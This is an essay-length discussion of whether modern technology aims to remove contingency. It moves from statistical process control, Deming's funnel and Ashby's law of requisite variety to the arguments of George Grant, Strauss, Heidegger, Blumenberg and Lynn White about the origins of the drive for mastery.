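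Shewhart's solution was the control chart, which he sketched in a memo in May 1924. He wrote that the chart should indicate whether the product was satisfactory (the memo is reprinted in Hunter's *The First Control Chart*). An operator plots measurements in the order they occur, with a line at the average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. If a machine cuts rods with an average length of 100 millimetres and a standard deviation of 0.1, the limits are 99.7 and 100.3. The operator ignores a rod of 100.2 millimetres, but after one of 100.5 he looks for a cause, such as a worn blade.

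Shewhart called causes of the second kind *assignable* and the rest *chance causes*. Chance causes, such as slight unevenness in the metal, are real, but there are many of them and each has little effect. According to Eisenhart, once the assignable causes are gone, no adjustment can reduce the variation further, and a manufacturer who wants less of it has to introduce a new process.

The limits depend partly on cost. Shewhart set them at three standard deviations because experience with many industrial processes had shown him that this roughly balanced the cost of false alarms against the cost of missing real trouble. If the measurements follow the usual bell curve, a stable process produces a false alarm about once in 370 points. Narrower limits would catch more worn blades, but operators would waste more time looking for faults that don't exist. Shewhart wanted to know which causes were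 worth looking for, a narrower aim than Bacon's hope of discovering them all.

Shewhart's definition of control is correspondingly modest. In his 1931 book, quoted in Pyzdek's *Statistical Process Control*, he calls a phenomenon controlled when past experience allows people to predict, "at least within limits", how it will vary. A process can therefore be under control and still produce bad rods, if customers need them accurate to a tenth of a millimetre and they predictably vary by more than that.

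W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who lectured on Shewhart's methods in Japan in 1950, used a funnel to show why needless correction does harm. Georgantzas and Orsini's *Tampering Dynamics* reports that he credited the idea to Lloyd Nelson, though the Deming Institute names Deming as its inventor. An experimenter drops marbles through the funnel onto a sheet of paper marked with a target, and each marble rolls a little before stopping near the target. After every drop the experimenter can move the funnel, and Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* quotes Deming's four rules for doing so. In the table, σ² is the variance of a single drop from a fixed funnel.

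| Rule | Position of the funnel for the next drop | Effect on a stable process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over the target, always | Variance stays at σ² |
| 2 | Moved from its present position by the last error, in the opposite direction | Variance doubles to 2σ² |
| 3 | As far from the target as the last marble, on the opposite side | Marbles swing ever more widely from side to side |
| 4 | Directly over the last marble | Marbles wander off without limit |

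Rule 2 looks sensible. If a marble stops two centimetres too far to the right, the experimenter moves the funnel two centimetres to the left. To see why this fails, measure everything from the target along one line. Let *f* be the position of the funnel, *e* the random error of a drop, and *x* = *f* + *e* the place where the marble stops. Then rule 2 gives:

*f*ₙ₊₁ = *f*ₙ − *x*ₙ = *f*ₙ − (*f*ₙ + *e*ₙ) = −*e*ₙ

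*x*ₙ₊₁ = *f*ₙ₊₁ + *e*ₙ₊₁ = *e*ₙ₊₁ − *e*ₙ, with variance σ² + σ² = 2σ²

When errors are random, the last one has no bearing on the next, so correcting for it adds a second random error to the one that would have occurred anyway. Georgantzas and Orsini give the example of a conference room where each person who comes in feels too hot or too cold and changes the thermostat, which makes the temperature vary more over the day. The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes a catapult experiment in which volunteers got the most variation when they made whatever adjustments they thought necessary to hit the target. They reduced it considerably by keeping the catapult still and launching the same way every time.

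The lesson applies only if the process is stable, and many are not. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the situations Deming describes are uncommon in continuous industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. In a chemical plant, for example, a change in the raw material may last for hours. Suppose the table under the funnel slides a little in an unpredictable direction after each drop, and the slides add up. Under rule 1 the marbles would end up far from the target, while rule 2 would cancel every slide except the latest.

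Engineers can also compromise by correcting only a fraction *g* of each error, which raises the variance of a stable process to 2σ²/(2 − *g*). Correcting a fifth of every error therefore adds only about 11% to the variance, and it will gradually bring a drifting process back. So Deming's funnel is an argument against correcting errors that do not persist, not against correction in general.

### Feedback and Ashby's law

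Rule 2 is a simple case of *feedback*, in which the result of one action helps to determine the next. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. The designer has to know what a heater does, but nobody has to know why the room cooled, because the response is the same for an open window as for a change in the weather. Feedback is a partial exception to Bacon's rule that power over effects requires knowledge of causes, since it can remove the effects of causes that no one has identified.

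Feedback works poorly when there is a delay between an action and its effect. Someone under a cold shower turns up the hot tap, feels no change because the hot water is still in the pipe, and turns it up further. A moment later the water scalds him, and he turns the tap down too far. Feedback also comes too late for a disturbance that does all its damage at once.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the general study of such systems, which he called cybernetics, and later warned about machines that learn. *Requisite Complexity* quotes his definition of cybernetics as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, then asked how much any regulator could achieve. His answer was the *law of requisite variety*, under which the number of responses available to a regulator limits how far it can reduce the number of possible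 outcomes.

Suppose the weather can push a room's temperature away from its setting by any whole number of degrees from −4 to +4, which makes nine possible disturbances. The air-conditioning unit can raise the temperature by three degrees, lower it by three degrees, or do nothing.

| Push from the weather | Best response | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| −4, −3 or −2 | +3 | −1, 0 or +1 |
| −1, 0 or +1 | 0 | −1, 0 or +1 |
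| +2, +3 or +4 | −3 | −1, 0 or +1 |

The unit has cut nine possible results to three, and no other way of using three responses could do better. Nine disturbances share three responses, so at least one response must serve three or more of them. That response leads to a different temperature for each disturbance, so at least three outcomes remain. In general, with *D* disturbances and *R* responses, there are at least *D*/*R* outcomes. The unit would need nine responses to hold the room at exactly one temperature. According to the Cybernetics Society, Ashby put it "picturesquely" as "only variety can destroy variety".

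The law is a theorem about counting, so no invention can overturn it, but it has assumptions. It takes for granted that different disturbances have different effects whenever the response is the same. Thick walls would violate this, because they keep out small changes in the weather without any response at all. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, allow for such buffering with an extra term *K*. If *V* is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law becomes

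*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses) − *K*.

The law also gives only the minimum number of responses a regulator needs. A regulator with enough responses can still fail if it detects the disturbance too late or chooses the wrong response. And the law counts outcomes as different even when the difference doesn't matter. If nobody in the room minds an error of one degree, three responses are enough.

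Heylighen and Joslyn object to the popular version of the law of requisite variety, according to which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its environment. Their counterexample is a bacterium, which uses chance to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment. Its only two actions are to make its random movements more or less frequent. The example shows how little a controller needs to know, though one could reply that the random movements supply the missing variety, since they take the bacterium in many different directions.

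Heylighen and Joslyn also note that a system can potentially meet an unlimited variety of disturbances. If so, a machine with a limited number of responses cannot prepare for each one separately and will need buffers or some tolerance for error. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which defines control in terms of setting and achieving goals, includes requisite variety among the conditions for control. The unlimited variety of disturbances is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to remove contingency altogether, but it does not refute the contingency thesis, because the thesis is about what modern technology aims at, and people can aim at something impossible.

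### Technologies that need chance

Some modern methods introduce chance on purpose. In a randomised trial, doctors use random numbers to decide which patients receive a treatment. If they chose the patients themselves, they might pick the healthier ones and then credit the treatment with their recovery. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has thought of.

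In 1948, Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of this kind that compared 55 tuberculosis patients who received the antibiotic streptomycin with 52 who had only bed rest. After six months, 4 of the first group and 14 of the second had died. The investigators calculated that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in a hundred. Greek physicians could never show that their patients would not have recovered without treatment. The trial could not show this for any one patient either, but it could show that more patients in the group survived because of the drug.

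Statisticians use chance in a similar way when they question a random sample of a population instead of everybody. According to *Hacking 1990*, most professionals now think a representative sample gives more accurate information than a full census, an idea that was unthinkable for most of the nineteenth century.

Engineers also use random variation to find designs. In an evolutionary search, a computer program makes random changes to a set of designs, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. NASA engineers used this method to design an antenna that flew on three small satellites in 2006. The antenna looks like a bent paper clip. Bacon had hoped to reach such unexpected inventions through knowledge of causes. Evolutionary search finds some of them by trial and error, though a computer can run the trials very fast and test each result to measure progress.

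Defenders of the contingency thesis can reply that all these people still want predictable results. The insurer wants a steady total of claims, the manufacturer wants rods within limits, and the doctors want a treatment they can rely on. Hacking's history supports this reply. He argues in *The Taming of Chance* that the more indeterminism people see in the world, the more control and intervention they expect in their lives, and the less freedom. People who know the odds are also tempted to change them. London's early fire insurers soon ran their own fire brigades, and a government that knows its yearly number of crimes can try to reduce it.

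The reply is largely right about what people want, but it weakens the thesis. An insured house may still burn or not burn, and even the yearly number of fires is only probable. Insurance makes the loss affordable without removing any of the contingency. If a defender of the thesis counts this as overcoming contingency, it is hard to imagine a useful technology that would not count.

One way to separate the cases is to ask whether people would give up chance if they could have certainty just as easily. Most households would prefer a house that cannot burn to an insurance policy. A manufacturer would prefer a machine whose rods never vary. Doctors would not need random numbers if they knew how each patient would fare with and without the drug, and engineers would stop their random search if they could calculate the best antenna directly. These people accept chance because they have nothing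 better, as one would expect from the contingency thesis.

Other people want the unpredictability itself. A lottery needs draws that no one can foresee, even though its operator counts on a steady income. To control who receives a payment, a bank protects it with random keys, which would be useless if a thief could predict them.

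## The argument that modern technology aims to remove contingency

Lotteries and random keys are awkward for the thesis that modern technology aims to remove contingency, because they produce chance on purpose. The Canadian philosopher George Grant (1918–1988) knew that people want many different things from their machines, but he argued that these wants rest on shared assumptions about knowledge and goodness, which include the aim of overcoming chance. He made the case in *In Defense of North America* (Grant, 2011) and *Thinking about Technology* (Grant, 2001), reprints of essays from 1969 and the 1980s. The earlier essay calls the drive to overcome chance the "motive force" behind the people who developed modern technique.

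Grant does not number his premises, but his argument comes to roughly this:

1. Modern science is shaped from the start toward making things happen.
2. Modern people understand goodness as the freedom to bring about what they want.
3. They therefore regard whatever happens unbidden as a defect.
4. They extend the aim of mastery from nature to human beings.
5. They meet the troubles that technology causes with more technology.

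If all this is true, the project has no built-in stopping point, because people respond to success by wanting something new and to failure by looking for better tools.

Grant writes that people trust so much in overcoming chance that they think technology can solve every human situation, and that they treat all of nature as raw material. He comes close to saying that they regard the unbidden as a defect.

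### Knowing and making

Grant starts from the word "technology". Europeans complain that North Americans misuse it, since its Greek parts mean the systematic study of an art, and the tools themselves should be called "technique". Grant prefers the North American usage because it suggests that knowing and making have grown into each other. He notes that "applied" literally means "folded towards". After Einstein advised Roosevelt that the United States could build atomic weapons, the government applied physics in the ordinary sense. But Grant thinks physics was already folded towards such uses, in a way that Greek and Chinese science were not. He cites Bacon and Descartes as evidence, and admits that nobody yet understands why modern science took this form.

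Many scientists have sought knowledge with no use in mind. Einstein worked out general relativity by 1915 because he wanted to understand gravity, and about sixty years passed before engineers needed it for satellite navigation. Grant could cite the same example in his support, since the theory proved useful although nobody had planned it. A modern theory usually describes what will happen under given conditions, so anyone who can create those conditions can produce the result. The premise therefore holds for the form of modern knowledge, though not for the motives of everyone who seeks it. This limited version proves less than Grant wants, because people can know how to produce a result without ever doing so.

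### A sentence about computers

Grant spends much of *Thinking about Technology* on a remark by a computer scientist: "The computer does not impose on us the ways it should be used." The scientist wanted to reassure people who feared computers would manage their lives. He meant that tools are neutral and only their users' purposes are good or bad.

Grant first attacks the words "does not impose". He says computers exist because of a particular way of knowing, in which people summon things before them as objects and demand the reasons why those things are as they are. He calls this a *destiny*, meaning the basic assumptions that most people in a civilisation inherit and take for granted. He concludes that because destinies impose themselves on people, the computer does too. This does not follow, because something that imposes on people can lead to things that do not, such as a park bench that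 a town buys with tax money.

Grant's argument about the words "the ways" is stronger. Schools kept computer records of children's skills and behaviour. To store such facts, a clerk has to sort them into categories, which make different children look alike. Grant's other example is the car. Canadians wanted efficient cars for much the same reasons as Americans did. They did not intend to become more like Americans, but the cars came with huge corporations and a way of living that tied Canada to the United States. Grant says that seventy-five years earlier, someone could have said that the car does not impose the ways it should be used, and nobody would have disagreed. He adds that only societies with large corporations can build computers, so computers permit some forms of community and exclude others.

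Parts of this argument now look wrong. Grant repeats an economist's estimate that IBM, if it kept growing at the same rate, would be larger than any national economy within thirty years, but it came nowhere near that size. Computers have also helped people with rare diseases or little-spoken languages to find one another, so not all their effects make the world more uniform. But a factory for advanced chips costs billions, as Grant would have expected, and his example of the car holds up well. Each household that bought a car made life a little harder for neighbours without one, as bus companies lost passengers and shops moved out of walking distance. Defenders of technology's neutrality can rightly say that people chose cars and could have built their towns differently, but those choices still put pressure on neighbours who had not bought one.

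So tools are not neutral in the sense the computer scientist needed. But this gives little support to the claim that modern technology aims to remove contingency. Cars can reshape a country without being part of any attempt to remove chance, and they also caused a great many accidents.

The last word Grant examines is "should". It comes from "shall", which once meant to owe, as when Chaucer writes of the faith "I shal to god and yow". Grant asks whether people owe the just use of computers to one another, to nature, to reason or to God. In the older Western view, he says, people are bound by justice and find what they are fitted for by obeying it. Modern people think of goodness as freely creating a rich life, and they accept limits only as the terms of a contract, so every "should" is now conditional. Grant refuses to call this nihilism, because people who approve of sexual freedom or scientific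 progress plainly have a conception of the good.

Here Grant writes that "men overcame chance by technology". He explains overcoming chance as the liberty to make happen what we want to make happen, which is much weaker than removing contingency. Someone with central heating has overcome chance in this sense because she can have a warm room whenever she likes, even though the weather is still contingent and the boiler may break down.

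Grant's account of goodness is too sweeping. Immanuel Kant, a founder of modern ethics, based his moral philosophy on unconditional commands. The United Nations Convention against Torture (1984) allows no exceptional circumstances to justify torture. Grant might answer that the convention's supporters cannot say to whom they owe the duty not to torture. That may be true of many of them, but people can be certain of a duty they cannot explain. His description fits people better when they are deciding what to buy or build.

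### Misfortune, medicine and repair

People come to resent a misfortune once somebody could have prevented it. In John McPhee's reporting from the Mississippi, as retold in Comment, local people put up with whatever the river did as long as nobody could do anything about it. After engineers built structures to control the river, the same people complained when the managers' decisions produced the same conditions. This fits what Protagoras said about pity and blame.

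But this supports a narrower premise than the argument needs. The people on the Mississippi objected to harm that someone had allowed. People usually don't mind an unexpected call from an old friend, and football supporters would lose interest if they knew the score beforehand. Unbidden events count as defects only if they cause harm and someone could have stopped them. Technology steadily increases the number of events that someone could have stopped, but it does not make welcome surprises harmful.

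Grant has better evidence that the aim of mastery extends to human beings. He writes that rulers and educators now want "mastery of ourselves", which generally means the mastery of other people. He mentions bureaucracy, mass education and the media, but he criticizes medicine most. Its powers came mostly from people who wanted to improve human life, yet he thinks the profession became a chief instrument of social control as it took over the care of the mind and worked more closely with administrators and the police.

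Grant's premise about altering human beings holds up best of his premises. Bacon had wanted to alter them too, and *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (Thomson, 2025) describes how much closer biologists have come to doing so. Doctors have used the gene-editing method CRISPR to treat sickle cell anaemia, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui used it on embryos to try to make twin girls resistant to HIV. Thomson also notes that the line between therapy and enhancement has always been blurry, and gives the example of a caffeine addict's first cup of the morning.

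Grant says that the political response to pollution and similar crises has been to call for still more technology. His most vivid example is the osprey, whose eggs were failing because of chemicals that people had released. But the osprey recovered through a ban rather than new technology. In 1972 the United States prohibited most uses of DDT, the insecticide chiefly to blame. Farmers largely turned to other insecticides, which fits Grant's pattern. Still, the government gave up a powerful means of controlling insects once the harm was clear, which shows that people can break the strong habit of adding technology.

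Grant takes seriously the hopes behind the project he describes. He writes that modern people believed mastering nature would overcome hunger, labour, disease and war, and so make possible a worldwide society of free and equal people. He insists on "looking squarely at the justice in those hopes", and he has no patience with comfortable Westerners who claim to be tired of worldly things. In the earlier essay he reminds readers that the petrol engine met a real need among people who had to live through harsh winters and across great distances.

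This concession strengthens his argument. If people pursued mastery only out of greed, they could stop by becoming less greedy. But if most steps towards mastery relieve somebody's suffering, stopping means refusing help to people who need it.

### Strauss on chance, Heidegger on stock

Grant acknowledged an enormous debt to Leo Strauss for his understanding of this history. Strauss's account in *The Three Waves of Modernity* begins with politics. He says Plato and Aristotle thought the best political order depended on luck. Plato's required philosophy and political power to come together, which was unlikely, and Aristotle's required a suitable territory and people, which no founder can supply. According to Strauss, Machiavelli lowered the goal from an order that makes people virtuous to one that fits what most of them already desire. He also held that an outstanding man could turn even a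 corrupt people into a suitable one, so a founder need not wait for luck.

Strauss concludes that "the political problem becomes a technical problem". He cites Kant's remark that even a nation of devils could establish a state, provided they had sense.

The two changes reduce the power of chance in different ways. Choosing an easier goal makes success more likely but gives people no more control over chance. A constitution designed for selfish citizens, for example, does not depend on the luck of getting good ones, and it can survive some bad rulers much as Machiavelli's dikes survive a flood. Only the claim that a founder can remake a people comes near to conquering chance, and Machiavelli himself left half of human affairs to fortune.

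Strauss adds that modern science gave up the concept of chance when it gave up purposes in nature. Aristotle had defined chance by reference to possible goals, so the concept has little use if nature has no goals. According to Strauss, nature then becomes a chaos for people to reduce to order, and in that sense an enemy.

Strauss also briefly doubts whether modernity is a single project, given its variety. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, for instance, protested against the reduction of politics to technique that Strauss describes. Strauss answers that modern political philosophy began by rejecting an older one, so if the older one was unified, the modern one must be too. But people can reject the same thing for different reasons, as Lutherans and atheists both reject the Pope's authority. Strauss is more convincing when he finds the same hope in two opposed thinkers. Marx looked forward to a classless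 society and Nietzsche to a higher kind of human being, but in Strauss's reading both expected the rule of chance to end.

In his lecture *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger accepts that technology is a means to human ends, but he thinks this definition, though correct, conceals what is new about modern technology. He also thinks people are most helpless before technology when they regard it as neutral. According to Philosophy Now's *Heidegger and Faulkner Against Modern Technology*, he gave the lecture in Munich in November 1953, after reworking a talk he had given to businessmen in Bremen four years earlier.

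Heidegger says that things now appear in a new way. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, but coal lies in a stockpile until someone wants its heat, and an airliner on the runway stands ready for take-off. He calls things that appear as the coal and the airliner do *standing-reserve*, or stock on call, and he calls this way of appearing *enframing* (in German, *Ge-stell*). Thomson describes technology in this sense as a "historical mode of ontological disclosure", which is roughly the way things appear to people as what they are during some period. The Rhine appears as a supplier of water power when it has a power station in it. Even as a tourist sight, it is something the holiday industry keeps available for inspection. People can appear as stock too, for example when employers talk about human resources.

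Stockpiles connect enframing with chance, because the owner of a coal heap can have power whenever he wants it, without waiting for the wind as a miller must. But the contrast with the past is less sharp than Heidegger makes it. Medieval millers dammed streams to keep water ready for the wheel, and ancient rulers filled granaries against bad harvests. Modern industry keeps far more in reserve, and perhaps it also makes a river harder to see as anything but a resource.

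Heidegger observes that the will to mastery becomes more urgent the more technology threatens to slip from human control. He doesn't think that this will can succeed on its own terms, because someone who tries to get technology in hand still thinks of it as an instrument, and so misses the way of seeing that makes mastery seem necessary. (Thomson extends the thought to AI.)

Strauss, Heidegger and Grant disagree about who is responsible for the modern project. According to Strauss, particular thinkers began it and knew what they were doing. Heidegger denies that anyone began it. He says that people build the power stations but do not control how things show themselves, and that their activity only responds to this. Strictly speaking, he does not think that technology aims at anything, so defenders of the contingency thesis cannot count him as an ally without qualification. Grant is between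 the two. He speaks of destiny, as Heidegger does, but he also says that Westerners *willed* the union of knowing and making. He gives Christianity, and Protestantism in particular, a different role than Strauss does.

They also disagree about the Greeks. Strauss thinks liberal democracy still draws support from premodern thought, and Grant looks to Plato for a justice that does not depend on what people want. Heidegger traces the problem back much further than Machiavelli. According to Urbanomic, he treats enframing as a necessary consequence of Western metaphysics, and he himself says that reality has shown itself in the light of Ideas since the time of Plato. He looks to art and patient questioning for help, and says that human activity can never directly counter the danger. Muncaster (2008), in *The Influence of Jacques Ellul, Martin Heidegger and Simone Weil*, reports that Grant admired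 the depth of Heidegger's account but could not support it, because it seemed to leave no room for the Christian God.

### Profit, war and play

Hardly anyone builds a machine to abolish contingency. Companies want profits, armies want to win, and people buy game consoles to play.

Heidegger's reply about profit is that it is one link in a chain of things that must all be available on demand. A forester who measures felled timber may walk the same path as his grandfather, but he now works to the demands of the timber industry, which is run for profit, whether he knows it or not. The industry supplies cellulose because printers need paper, and newspapers and magazines use the paper to supply a set pattern of opinion on demand. Grant makes a similar point about politics. He says that the directors of General Motors and the followers of the radical philosopher Herbert Marcuse "sail down the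 same river in different boats", because the freedom that Marcuse promised also assumes that people have already conquered nature.

Both replies show that people with different aims need dependable means, but people have needed these in every age and for almost every purpose. A burglar and a baker both want to know when a shop closes, but that doesn't mean they share a project. Some purposes also call for more uncertainty. Each side in a war tries to surprise the other, and a new weapon makes the enemy's future harder to predict. Game designers add random events to keep players from getting bored.

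The thesis is more plausible if it describes a trend in technology rather than an aim. Firms with dependable machines tend to drive out firms with unreliable ones, and something similar is true of armies. Competition could therefore make a society's equipment more and more predictable without anyone intending it. The trend could change direction wherever unpredictability gave a greater advantage.

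### Does technology have an essence?

Towards the end of the twentieth century, many philosophers of technology stopped asking about technology as such and began to study particular devices and their users. Dutch philosophers called this the *empirical turn*. Andrew Feenberg, an American philosopher who had studied with Marcuse, argued in *Questioning Technology* (1999) that technology has no essence apart from the way people design and use it. One of his favourite examples is the Minitel, a terminal that the French telephone service gave to households in the 1980s for looking up information. The engineers had not settled its purpose, because users began sending one another messages on it, often flirtatious ones, and the system changed to suit them.

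In *What Things Do* (2005), the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argued that Heidegger looks only for the conditions that make technology possible and so overlooks what actual things do. Verbeek later studied ultrasound scans in pregnancy. A scan presents the foetus as a possible patient and makes the expectant parents responsible for decisions they would not otherwise have faced. This case partly supports Grant, since a condition that used to be a matter of chance becomes something the parents chose to accept. But Verbeek drew this from a close study of one device, and he would not expect other technologies, such as the bicycle, to have the same effect.

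Heidegger anticipated part of this objection. He says that enframing is not a feature that turbines, radio transmitters and cyclotrons have in common, in the way that oaks and birches are all trees. A list of very different devices therefore does not refute him. But it is hard to say what would, because if the Rhine counts as stock on call both when it drives turbines and when tourists admire it, any example can be made to fit.

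Heidegger's approach also hides differences that matter more than the similarities, such as the difference between growing food and murdering people. In the Bremen version of the lecture, Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. He dropped the comparison from the text he published.

Grant can avoid this problem because his argument does not require technology to have an essence. He defines a destiny as a set of assumptions that most people in a civilisation inherit. Whether people hold those assumptions is a question of fact, so historical evidence can count for or against his account. The growth of genetic medicine supports it, while the ban on DDT counts against it.

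### One harm at a time

People can want to remove particular harms without wanting to remove all contingency. Comment makes this point against Hartmut Rosa, who says people control a part of the world totally when they know about it, can reach it, can manage it and can make it useful. The polio vaccine seems to meet all these conditions, and people were plainly right to develop it. A doctor who vaccinates children against polio has no reason to control their friendships as well, because friendships are not diseases. Engineers also do not always impose their will on nature. Otto Lilienthal, whose gliders Wilbur Wright admired, worked out his principles of flight by studying birds.

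Grant's best reply comes from a public debate about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. People who felt uneasy about the research spoke of its immediate dangers. Once scientists had shown how to deal with them, Grant says, "the case was closed". He thinks some critics also sensed a deeper, long-range loss but could not express it, because they shared their opponents' language of progress and of human beings making their own future. In that language, only a danger that someone can specify counts against a technique. Grant contrasts an old maxim, which he takes to mean that not everything possible should exist, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it.

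Muncaster quotes the poet Dennis Lee, who called Grant's position a "checkmate" because every standard people use to judge a technique turns out to express technological thinking. If that were strictly true, Grant could not have written his own essays. Modern standards can also condemn modern inventions. Ten years after armies first used poison gas on a large scale, governments signed a treaty banning its use in war. Grant also does not say what good recombinant DNA would take away, whereas people with diabetes have injected insulin made by genetically altered bacteria since the 1980s.

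His point about judging one technique at a time is harder to answer. Suppose the farmers of a valley drain their wet fields one by one, each for a good reason. Eventually no marsh is left, though nobody wanted to destroy it or considered its loss. People who judge each new technique only by the harm it may do can likewise remove a great deal of contingency without deciding to. In this limited sense the project has no built-in limit, and someone has to set one, as the American government did with DDT.

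Governments stepped in again after He Jiankui's experiment on embryos. China imprisoned him for three years, and Thomson reports that nineteen countries imposed a moratorium on all embryo editing. Some people objected because the experiment reminded them of eugenics. But most of the ethical problems Thomson lists are dangers of the kind Grant had in mind. The experiment was secret and had no adequate review, the parents did not know the nature of the treatment, other ways of preventing infection existed, and the editing might cause unintended changes that later generations would inherit. A more careful team with safer methods could fix most of these problems. Anyone who still objected would have to explain what good a child loses when someone else chooses her genes.

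## Where the desire for control comes from

People have always wanted food, health and safety, but few societies have dreamed of anything like Salomon's House. An explanation of the modern drive for mastery therefore has to cover why it arose when it did, as well as why it is so strong. George Grant thought that modern people share assumptions that push them to master nature, and he traced those assumptions partly to Protestant theology. Other writers point to the theology of the late Middle Ages, or to Western Christianity as a whole. Philosophers, anthropologists and psychologists have looked instead to the fear of chance, which people feel everywhere.

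### A God whom nobody could predict

In the fourteenth century, the English friar William of Ockham taught that God could have made any world that involves no contradiction. In his view, fire heats things because God willed it, and God could have willed that it cool them. Earlier theologians had also believed in an all-powerful God, but many were more confident that human reason could see why he made the world as he did. Aristotle had thought the order of the world eternal, whereas Ockham thought God chose it for reasons nobody could discover.

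The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg thought the modern age began as an answer to this God. In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (Blumenberg, 1983; first published in German in 1966), he calls the doctrine *theological absolutism* and argues that it left people with no assurance that nature suited their needs or that they could understand it. They responded with *self-assertion*. They stopped relying on the order of the world and tried to find out how things behave so that they could arrange them for themselves. *The Genesis of Hans Blumenberg's "Legitimacy of the Modern Age"* (2003) traces his view to an early engagement with Husserl and Heidegger. Unlike Heidegger, he thought the modern response was justified.

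Descartes is the best evidence for this account. In his *Meditations* (1641), he supposes that a powerful deceiver controls everything he perceives, and looks for something that even this deceiver could not make false. He also believed that God had freely decided the truths of geometry. According to Blumenberg, Leibniz objected that a triangle would then have its properties by a kind of privilege rather than because it is a triangle.

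Blumenberg was arguing against Karl Löwith, a German philosopher who had claimed in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the modern belief in progress is Christian hope in a worldly form. Blumenberg replied that people bring about progress by their own work within history, while the Last Judgment interrupts history from outside. He added that for most of the Christian era believers feared the end of the world more than they hoped for it, which gave them little reason to build for the future. He thought the idea of progress came from more limited experiences, such as the discovery that scientists who share a method can build on one another's results over generations.

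He explains the resemblance to Christianity by what he calls *reoccupation*. When people stop believing an answer, they often keep asking the question and expect the next doctrine to answer it. Christians had themselves inherited a question from Greek philosophers, who had asked what perfect happiness consists in. The scriptures said little about what eternal life would be like, so Christian authors borrowed the philosophers' ideal of contemplation and made it the contemplation of God.

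This suggests a way to divide the contingency thesis. Someone could defend dikes and vaccines as reasonable self-assertion and still think that technology inherited from religion the hope of abolishing chance altogether, because only a God could have promised complete security.

Blumenberg's theory has trouble explaining cases outside Europe. In the eleventh century the Muslim theologian al-Ghazali argued that cotton burns when it touches fire only because God makes it burn, and that God could do otherwise. He was attacking followers of Aristotle, much as Ockham's generation did, but no programme like Bacon's followed. Belief in a God of unlimited will is therefore not enough to produce such a programme. Europeans also had other reasons to distrust nature, such as the Black Death, which killed at least a third of them in the years after 1347. Blumenberg also relies mostly on philosophers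 and theologians. His case would be stronger if surgeons, navigators and millwrights had left signs of the same worry about God.

### Calvinists and the new science

Grant also starts from a God of pure will, but in his account people obey this God, while in Blumenberg's they defend themselves against him. Grant accepts that Calvinists did not begin modern science, but he wants to know why they took to it so readily, especially in England and the Netherlands.

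Part of Grant's answer is that scientists and Protestant theologians had a common enemy in the medieval version of Aristotle. Scientists thought the doctrine of purposes in nature kept people from observing the world as it is. Theologians objected that it let people infer God's purposes from the world, and so explain evil away, when they should have looked to the crucifixion. Grant takes another reason from the German theologian Ernst Troeltsch. Calvinists saw God's activity as a series of separate acts of will, with no inner necessity connecting them. If they were right, nobody can work out how the world must be, so people have to examine particular things and judge them by their usefulness.

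The German sociologist Max Weber argued that the *worldly asceticism* of Calvinists, who worked hard and spent little on pleasure, helped capitalism to grow. Grant thinks the same people became the "shock troops" of mastery because their religion gave them neither a comforting ritual nor a natural theology. They had to serve God through practical work, and could never be sure they had done enough. They saw even their own bodies as instruments to subdue. In North America they also met a land so large and harsh that settling it became a battle. Later generations kept this energy after they lost the faith. Grant says they went on disciplining sex and laziness but freed greed and the desire for mastery from the old restraints.

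Bacon's talk of a dominion bequeathed by God fits Grant's account better than it fits Blumenberg's picture of people resisting theology. There is also some statistical evidence for Grant's view. In 1938 the American sociologist Robert Merton reported that 42 of the 68 early Royal Society members whose religion was known were Puritans, far more than their share of the population. Critics have objected that he counted almost any earnest English Protestant as a Puritan. Grant is explaining who welcomed the new science rather than who invented it, so the fact that Galileo and Descartes were Catholics doesn't refute him.

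Protestants may also have been good at practical work for more ordinary reasons, such as literacy. The economists Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found in 2009 that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were richer than Catholic ones, and that higher literacy could account for most of the difference. Luther had wanted everyone to read the Bible, and being able to read also helps with practical work. Some of that work began before Protestantism. The Dutch were organising local boards to maintain their dikes and drains by the thirteenth century, about three hundred years before Calvin.

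### Ploughs and saints

Lynn White, an American historian of medieval technology, placed the change much earlier. In a 1967 article in *Science*, he called Western Christianity the most human-centred religion the world has seen. Pagans had believed that every spring and tree had its own spirit, which a woodcutter had to placate. Christians dismissed the spirits, White argued, and so could exploit nature without caring about its feelings. He thought northern European peasants already treated the land more aggressively in the early Middle Ages, when they adopted a heavy plough that turned the soil over instead of scratching it. Older illustrated calendars had shown the months as passive figures, but by the ninth century calendars showed people ploughing, chopping down trees and butchering pigs.

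White knew that Greek Christians read the same Bible without becoming as inventive, and he attributed this to a difference in temperament. Greek theologians thought of sin mainly as blindness and of salvation as seeing clearly, whereas Latin ones thought of sin as bad conduct and of salvation as acting well. But this explanation makes the belief in human dominion over nature a much less important cause of inventiveness, since the Greeks held that belief too.

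The historian Jeremy Cohen traced how Jews and Christians read the command in Genesis to subdue the earth, and found in 1989 that ancient and medieval readers seldom took it as permission to exploit nature. In 1968 the geographer Yi-Fu Tuan had pointed out that the Chinese cut down huge forests despite a long tradition of reverence for nature. So people can damage nature without Christianity, and Genesis can be read for centuries without anyone finding Bacon's programme in it. White's early date is still useful because it shows that Europeans were good at machines before anyone wrote a philosophy of mastery, and their success with machines may have encouraged that philosophy.

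### The founders' second creation

In *The Second Creation and the Destruction of Worlds*, Marres (2026) asks why the people who run technology companies assume the world is theirs to transform. Her examples include satellites that would light the Earth at night and particles that would reflect sunlight back into space, though she notes that much of this exists only in investment brochures and on websites.

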